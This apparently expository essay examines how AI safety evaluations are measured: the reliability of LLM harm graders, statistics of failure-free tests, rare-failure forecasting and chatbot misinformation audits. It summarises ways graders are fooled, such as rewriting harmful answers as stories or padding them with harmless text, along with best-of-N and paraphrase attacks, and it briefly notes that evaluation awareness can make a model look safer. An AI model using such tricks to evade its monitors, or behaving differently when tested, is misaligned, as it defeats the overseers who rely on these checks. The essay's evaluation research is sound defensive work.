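Researchers usually check a grader by asking people to label some of the same answers. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a study of AI agents that fetch web pages, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had one annotator label 400 answers without knowing which models had written them. GPT-4o reached the same verdict on 86% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same sample, but the researchers compared them only with GPT-4o, which agreed with Claude on 92.1% of answers and with Gemini on 89.8%. The three graders evidently apply the rubric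 in much the same way, but the 86% is the only evidence of whether any of them applies it as a person would, and it comes from one annotator's labels.

A high percentage can also be misleading. If a grader and an expert each call 88% of answers harmful, they will agree on about 79% by chance (0.88² + 0.12²). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, allows for this. If the two actually agree on 86.8% of answers, kappa is only

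(0.868 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.37.

*MHSafeEval* reports that its grader agreed with mental-health experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of answers, but the kappas were between 0.33 and 0.39.

Nawal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.738 for agreement between GPT-4o and the annotator, which doesn't fit their other figures. GPT-4o labelled 78% of the sample harmful and agreed with the annotator on 86% of it, which would allow a kappa of about 0.67 at most. The 86% agreement is the safer figure to rely on.

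People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can do. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 answers, with two people labelling each answer. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the grader, so the grader agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded. Part of that drop occurs because they rated the second question from 1 to 5, and kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement.

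Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. When *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators, kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.59 for misinformation.

### Answers that are hard to grade

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found graders to be much less reliable. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and used a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT to pick out the harmful answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The researchers also tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these did only slightly better than chance.

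This doesn't mean that graders are wrong about half of all answers, because the sample contained only answers that one grader had already flagged. It left out the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The graders were also from 2024 or earlier. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 624 answers to two kinds of jailbreak and matched a human reviewer on all but nine. The reviewer was one of the study's authors but didn't see the grader's labels.

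Grader errors matter most for red teaming, because an attacker who collects many answers gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate sampled up to 10,000 times per request, and it had the lowest success rate once the researchers accounted for false flags.

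### What sways a grader

A language model can read the whole answer, whereas a keyword rule only searches for refusal phrases, but those phrases may still sway the model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed eleven graders an answer next to a copy that began with an apology and asked which was safer. The right verdict was a tie, since the rest of the text was identical. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time.

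The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the graders compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the win rate by up to 29 points. Length, which many researchers expect to matter, changed it by no more than 2.5 points.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects four graders, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. They had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, and a person who labelled the new versions agreed with every original label. In a separate test of deliberate tampering, they added harmless text before and after the unchanged answers.

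| Grader | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each harmful answer counts for two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. But the HarmBench grader missed 12 more harmful answers when they were written as stories, and WildGuard, the most accurate grader at the start, missed every harmful answer after the tampering. A developer who chose the most accurate grader on ordinary answers would have chosen the one that was easiest to fool.

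Graders also struggle to tell whether technical content is correct. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to write something plausible but wrong instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful attacks. A plain language-model grader counted 57.8%, and giving it web search reduced this only to 57.1%. Wu and colleagues' own method, which splits an answer into steps and checks each one online, still counted 42.2%. Nobody verified that every answer was wrong, so some of these verdicts may have been right.

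The order of the steps in a set of instructions can matter as much as their content. Wu and colleagues took harmless how-to guides and rearranged the steps so that the procedure could no longer work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had first accepted as usable, while the new method changed its verdict on 61.0%.

Whether a flag on a useless answer is a mistake depends on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had its labellers count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail. By that definition, StrongREJECT was right to flag most of the plausible but wrong answers, but those flags would be mistakes if harm depended on what a reader could do with the answer.

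Giving the grader a written policy may not settle this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 graders were about as accurate without a policy as with one. The researchers then changed the policy in ways that should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders altered only about 5%. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. The graders could apparently follow the new policy, but their training on what counts as unsafe often overrode it. Most of this evidence concerns graders judging requests, though the results for answers were similar.

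Some graders have fixed categories, which can leave out some harms. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not targeted manipulation.

### Grading a model from the same company

Most evidence that graders are lenient towards related models comes from tests of general quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders did. Hiding which model wrote an answer made little difference, so the graders were probably responding to something in the text.

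The only direct check on harmfulness grading found no leniency toward a model from the grader's own company. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude grade 125 answers from GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o. GPT-4o called 43.2% of them harmful and Claude 44.8%, a difference of two answers. This is reassuring about GPT-4o grading GPT-4.1, but it is weak evidence about other pairs of models.

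An easy precaution is to use a grader from a company whose models are not in the test. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to grade five models from other developers, and Claude's grades agreed with a human annotator's with a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of 185 answers.

### When harm is rare

A grader that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 10 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags about 109 answers, of which only 9 are harmful.

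| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |

The grader is right about 99.9% of the answers, yet only 9 of its 109 flags (about 8%) are correct. There are 10 harmful answers, so a tester who counted every flag as one would overstate the rate almost elevenfold. Improvements would also be hard to see. If a new model gave 5 harmful answers instead of 10, flags would fall only from about 109 to 104.

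A false-flag rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did well in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, wrongly flagged 6 of 258 harmless answers, or 2.3%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless answers would produce about 2,300 false flags. The rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, where most answers have nothing to do with harm, but a sample of 258 is too small to measure how much lower, because graders with true rates of 0.1% and 0.01% would both usually flag none of the answers.

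Many of OpenAI's traffic forecasts are for rates about as low as the one in this example. The company uses the same graders for the forecast and the later check, so false flags could appear in both. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the flagged answers were harmful.

### Remedies and their costs

People can review the flagged answers. Reviewing 109 flags is quick and would remove the false ones, but it would not find the harmful answer that the grader missed. Reviewing 2,300 false flags would take about 3,400 hours if each answer took the 1.47 hours that experts spent per item in the SciHazard study.

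Testers can also require two graders to agree before they count an answer as harmful. If the graders in the example made independent errors, this would cut the false flags from 100 to about 0.1 and still catch 81% of the harmful answers. In practice, graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were nearly unanimous on some requests and still wrong, and a grader's accuracy fell as low as 17% on answers that all the others misjudged.

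Graders can also differ in what they miss. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three graders in pairs and found kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks than the other two, so requiring its agreement would discard many of their flags on that subject. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from a panel of three graders, chosen partly for their opposing biases, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected the panel's verdicts.

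Another remedy is to correct the measured rate. Solving the previous section's formula for grader errors gives the true rate,

α = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Here *m* is the measured rate, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Testers can estimate *t* and *f* from a sample that people have labelled. For the two systems in that section's example, the formula gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which both equal the true rate of 50%.

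When harm is rare, a small error in *f* can make this correction badly wrong. In the example with 100,000 answers, the correction gives the right result if the testers know that *f* is 0.1%. If they estimate *f* at 0.08%, the corrected figure is about 32 harmful answers, more than three times the true number. If they estimate it at 0.11%, the corrected figure is negative.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags that people confirm. If they confirm 22%, a reported success rate of 50% becomes 11%. People need to label only flagged answers, but the method doesn't account for harmful answers that the grader missed. Finding those takes many labels when they are rare. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would have about a 1% chance of including the one that the grader missed.

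Testers may need a separate correction for each model they test. In Nawal and colleagues' sample, the kappa between the graders GPT-4o and Claude was 1.00 on answers from Mistral 7B but 0.52 on those from Llama 3.1 8B.

Publishing the rubric is easy, but it isn't enough to make a result repeatable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and used them to grade the same HarmBench answers. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version was best.

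Copyright requests caused much of the variation. Their harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about ten of the 13.4 points by which the average model's overall rate varied. Grading on more dangerous subjects seems to be much more stable than grading overall.

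Testers should also publish their threshold for harm. Nawal and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful. By that standard, an average of 74.5% of answers were harmful after a model had fetched a page for a harmful request. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to 59.5% and the rate for Llama 3.2 3B from 51.1% to 17.9%.

The main drawback of publishing everything is that a developer could train a model to score well with the grader. Testers can guard against this by having people or a private second grader check some of the answers.

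## How much a test without failures proves

Even if a perfect grader finds nothing wrong with a model's answers to 520 harmful requests, the model may still fail on other requests, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure. Statisticians can calculate how common the failure could be and still go unseen.

### The rule of three

A model that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as the first section explained. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

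*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts, and gives 0.58%. With 2,100 prompts and no failures, the bound falls to 0.14%. If the model fails one of the 520 prompts, the bound is 0.91%.

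The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand analysed it in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it when someone reports that an operation has had no complications so far.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If one developer tests a model on 100 prompts and another tests an equally safe model on 1,000, and neither sees a failure, their bounds are about 3% and 0.3%. Reading these as failure rates would make the first model look ten times as dangerous only because its test was smaller. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale, which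 can similarly make those side effects look more common than they are.

Estimating the failure rate itself requires a prior, an assumption made before the test about which rates are plausible. After 520 clean answers, two standard priors meant to be neutral give estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%, which differ by about a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. Testers of a new model could base the prior on its predecessors' failure rates.

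### How often an unsafe model passes

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Kaur calls this false certification and calculates its probability for eight published test sets. The same model has a 73% chance of passing the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and a 12% chance of passing the largest set, which has 2,100 questions. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 questions. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of passing a 520-prompt test.

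These calculations assume that every prompt tests the same kind of harm, but most test sets cover many kinds. AIR-Bench has about 18 requests per category, so finding no failures in one category shows only that the failure rate there is below about 15%.

### What a clean result adds

A clean result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would be much less likely to produce it than a safe one. The likelihood ratio measures this:

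Λ = [(1 − *pᵤ*) / (1 − *pₛ*)]^*n*,

where *pᵤ* is the failure rate of the unsafe model and *pₛ* that of the acceptable one. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable model.

Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that fails half as often. If their failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, they pass all 520 prompts with probabilities of 59.4% and 77.1%, so the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77. After seeing a model pass, someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that it was the unsafe one at 44%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ would be 0.073 and that chance would be about 7%.

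One failure can also be evidence for the acceptable model. At a 1% failure rate, the unsafe model would fail on about five of the 520 prompts, and the acceptable one on two or three. A single failure is fewer than expected from either, but it is about seven times as likely from the acceptable model. Kaur writes that at this rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily assume that the two results favour different models, when both favour the acceptable one. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure does favour the unsafe model, but only by a factor of 1.54.

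This comparison covers only the failure rate. A failure also proves that the model can give a harmful answer, and no number of harmless answers could disprove that.

### Which harms are common enough to certify

Testers can use the same formula to choose a sample size before the test begins. To reach a likelihood ratio of τ, they need approximately

*n* ≈ ln(1/τ) / [*pᵤ*(1 − *r*)]

prompts, where *r* is the acceptable model's failure rate divided by the unsafe model's. With *r* at one half, as in the examples above, the exact formula gives these sample sizes:

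| Purpose of the clean result | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

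The right row depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before the test, a clean result has to cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold to justify release. If those odds were only 1 to 10 before the test, a tenfold cut would be enough.

Kaur then considers a limit of 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result could halve the odds only if the unsafe failure rate were above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging their prompt sets, admit that a clean result can't certify safety, and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't claim that failures in any particular weapons category are this rare, because the true rates are largely unknown.

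The exact position of this boundary depends on assumptions that others could reasonably change. With a million trials, the boundary would fall to about 1.4 in a million. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would roughly halve the number of prompts needed. But under any of these assumptions, a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

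Telling two models apart takes more prompts than certifying one. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts per model would detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% only about 23% of the time, and that testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Giving both models the same prompts could reduce the number needed, as the section on fixed prompt sets explained, but in most cases it would still be far more than 520.

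### Similar prompts count for less

The sample sizes in the table apply to independent prompts. Reworded versions of the same request, or prompts written from one template, each provide less evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for such groups. It ranges from counting each prompt in full, when results within a group are unrelated, to counting the whole group as one prompt, when they are always the same.

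Survey researchers measure the loss of information with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. With 520 prompts in 52 groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts are then worth about 520 / 1.9 ≈ 274 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so here it would be 38% wider.

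Using 274 in the rule of three gives a bound of 1.1%, almost double the original 0.57%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and prefers the beta-binomial model, which lets each group of prompts have its own failure rate. With the same groups and ρ, that model gives a bound of about 0.82%. By either method, 520 grouped prompts are too few to reduce the odds by a factor of ten, even when the unsafe model fails once in 100 requests.

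AdvBench, the 520-prompt set in many of Kaur's examples, is very repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of its prompts were nearly identical to another prompt. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates by the looser standard. Similar wording doesn't prove that prompts fail together, so these percentages can't be converted directly into a design effect. Testers have to estimate ρ from the model's results.

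The loss can also be small. Jin and colleagues checked their own 200 questions on chemical and biological harm and counted 162 that were effectively distinct. They calculate that treating all 200 as independent would make the margin of error too narrow by a factor of only √(200/162) ≈ 1.11.

Collecting several answers to each prompt causes a related problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given at least one answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful answers, which is what users would experience.

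### What a failed attack proves

Kaur counts a red-team campaign of 100 messages as one trial when the testers choose each message in response to the last answer, because the messages are then not independent. To run a second trial, the testers would have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

If testers count a failed campaign of 100 attempts as 100 trials, they will put the model's failure rate below about 3%. If they count it as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Five failed campaigns would lower that bound to about 45%.

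A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the method is good at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀),

where *q*₁ is the method's success rate against unsafe models and *q*₀ its success rate against acceptable ones. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence about failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.13. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence at all.

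These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate *q*₁, testers can run the campaign against a model they know has the dangerous ability, such as a helpful-only version. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because someone must first establish by other means that a model is acceptable. Evaluation awareness can also make a model's resistance look more reassuring than it should.

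### From test prompts to real requests

Even a very large test bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of request it samples, unless testers assume that the model treats other kinds similarly. They can avoid this assumption by sampling from the requests they care about, as deployment simulation does for ordinary use.

Kaur measured how far two common prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by the words in each text and by a neural network's representation of its meaning. Prompts from the two sets had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but about 0.06 to the real messages.

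Some of this gap is unavoidable because ordinary chats cover every subject, so prompts on a few subjects will resemble each other more than they resemble those chats. AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real messages (0.014 to 0.020). Passing both tests therefore gives little extra assurance about ordinary use.

The comparison also doesn't show how closely the prompt sets resemble the real attacks they were designed to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing sets. That seems right for harms that only attackers seek, since more prompts of the same kind would narrow the bound without making it apply to anyone new.

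### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A test without failures shows only that every answer was harmless. It doesn't distinguish a request the model would always refuse from one that would produce a harmful answer once in 50 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each request's probability of producing a harmful answer to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

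They call the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of requests will usually include worse ones. Their method extrapolates this growth in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every request in a small sample.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
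3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in *n* would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

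| Number of requests | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly produce no harmful answers from this model. The developer could still see from the forecast that a million similar requests will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about 7% of the time.

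Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extreme events, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these produces the line that Jones and colleagues use. Only testing can show whether a particular model follows that pattern.

### How accurate the forecasts are

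Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and on versions of those models without chat training. They had another model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per request.

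The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating risk is usually less safe than overestimating it, and the simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

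A specific sentence represents harmful answers in general poorly, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per request and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also predicted correctly, in 75% of cases, whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. Searching complete answers is more realistic than looking for a specific sentence, though a keyword search is still a crude way to identify harmful answers.

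Developers can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests. That chance can be high even if no single request is very likely to produce one.

The largest test covered 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, but a popular service receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the later requests from the same source, and none of their simulated attackers learned from the model's answers. The method therefore addresses the small size of a test but not the problem of unrepresentative prompts.

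### Where the forecast breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

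They trace the errors to three causes, including chance and a curved tail. Chance matters because the line rests on a few extreme scores. When those scores are plotted in the usual way, chance tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. If the tail curves, the true risk rises faster or more slowly than the line.

The third cause is the most worrying for safety. If one request in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, but a million requests will include about 100. A line fitted to the common requests gives no information about the rare ones, even with a better statistical method.

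Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, use the sample to forecast the worst result in the remainder, and train the model to make that forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets.

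A model trained to be predictable can become so by failing more often. When the researchers left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare dangerous requests, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

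### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimate is the average of

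*h* × *P*(answer from the original) / *P*(answer from the unsafe version),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples will probably contain none. An unsafe version of the model that gives the same harmful answers once in ten tries would produce about 50. If each of these is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, it counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer, and the original's estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

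Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, they found at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. But they graded the answers with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader, and with so many answers per request, the 74.0% could be much too high even if the grader rarely mislabeled a harmless answer as harmful.

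Rewording also had a large effect. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst of the other 70%. But a random split would put versions of almost every original request in both parts. The result shows that they could predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

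A related method forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps repeating an attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow some requests to be much easier to break than others. If an attack has succeeded on a share *A* of requests after *n* attempts each, they predict that after *N* attempts it will have succeeded on

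1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*N*)^α,

where a lower α means that more of the requests are very hard to break. With a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Assuming that every request was equally easy to break would give more than 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They caution that α belongs to one set of requests and may change with another.

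For much rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks one tiny probability into a series of larger ones. For example, an event with a one in a billion chance could be the last of nine stages, each with a one in ten chance of following from the stage before. The experiments cover probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, but only in very small models, and the event is a particular next word (or part of a word) rather than a harmful answer.

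Some earlier methods often fail at this scale by returning an estimate of exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu's method often gave the best estimates when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the older method, while one deciding which of many warnings to investigate first might prefer the new one.

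## Whether misinformation and manipulation can be tested this way

The estimates in the previous section all depend on a count of harmful answers, so someone has to be able to recognise one. An expert can often recognise dangerous instructions from the text alone, and that judgment will still hold next year.

Misinformation and manipulation are harder to recognise. Events can make a true answer false within days. Persuasion is usually legitimate, as when a doctor urges a patient to stop smoking, so a grader can't mark an answer as harmful just because it tries to change someone's mind. The damage also occurs outside the text, in what people come to believe or in the combined effect of thousands of messages that each look harmless.

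### Auditing chatbots with known false claims

Auditors avoid part of the problem by starting with claims that fact-checkers have already disproved. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. An auditor can turn this claim into a neutral question (did Ukraine bomb the monastery?), a leading question that assumes the claim is true (why did Ukraine bomb it?), and a malicious request (write a news report blaming Ukraine). Lin and Blachez (2026) used all three forms in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, their work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

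The audit in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) used only neutral and leading questions. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test responses to 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. The testers put two questions about each claim to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots gave 180 answers in total.

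NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". Meta AI, for instance, accepted a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

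On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They were less likely than the search engines to fail completely, even though NPR judged the search engines leniently. A page of results passed if it had a single relevant link that didn't repeat the claim uncritically, although a user might have clicked on a different link. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

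Google objected that many answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Context helps, but many readers will stop before the sixth paragraph. Google is right that the questions are unusual, so the audit estimates how often a chatbot fails when someone asks about propaganda, not how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

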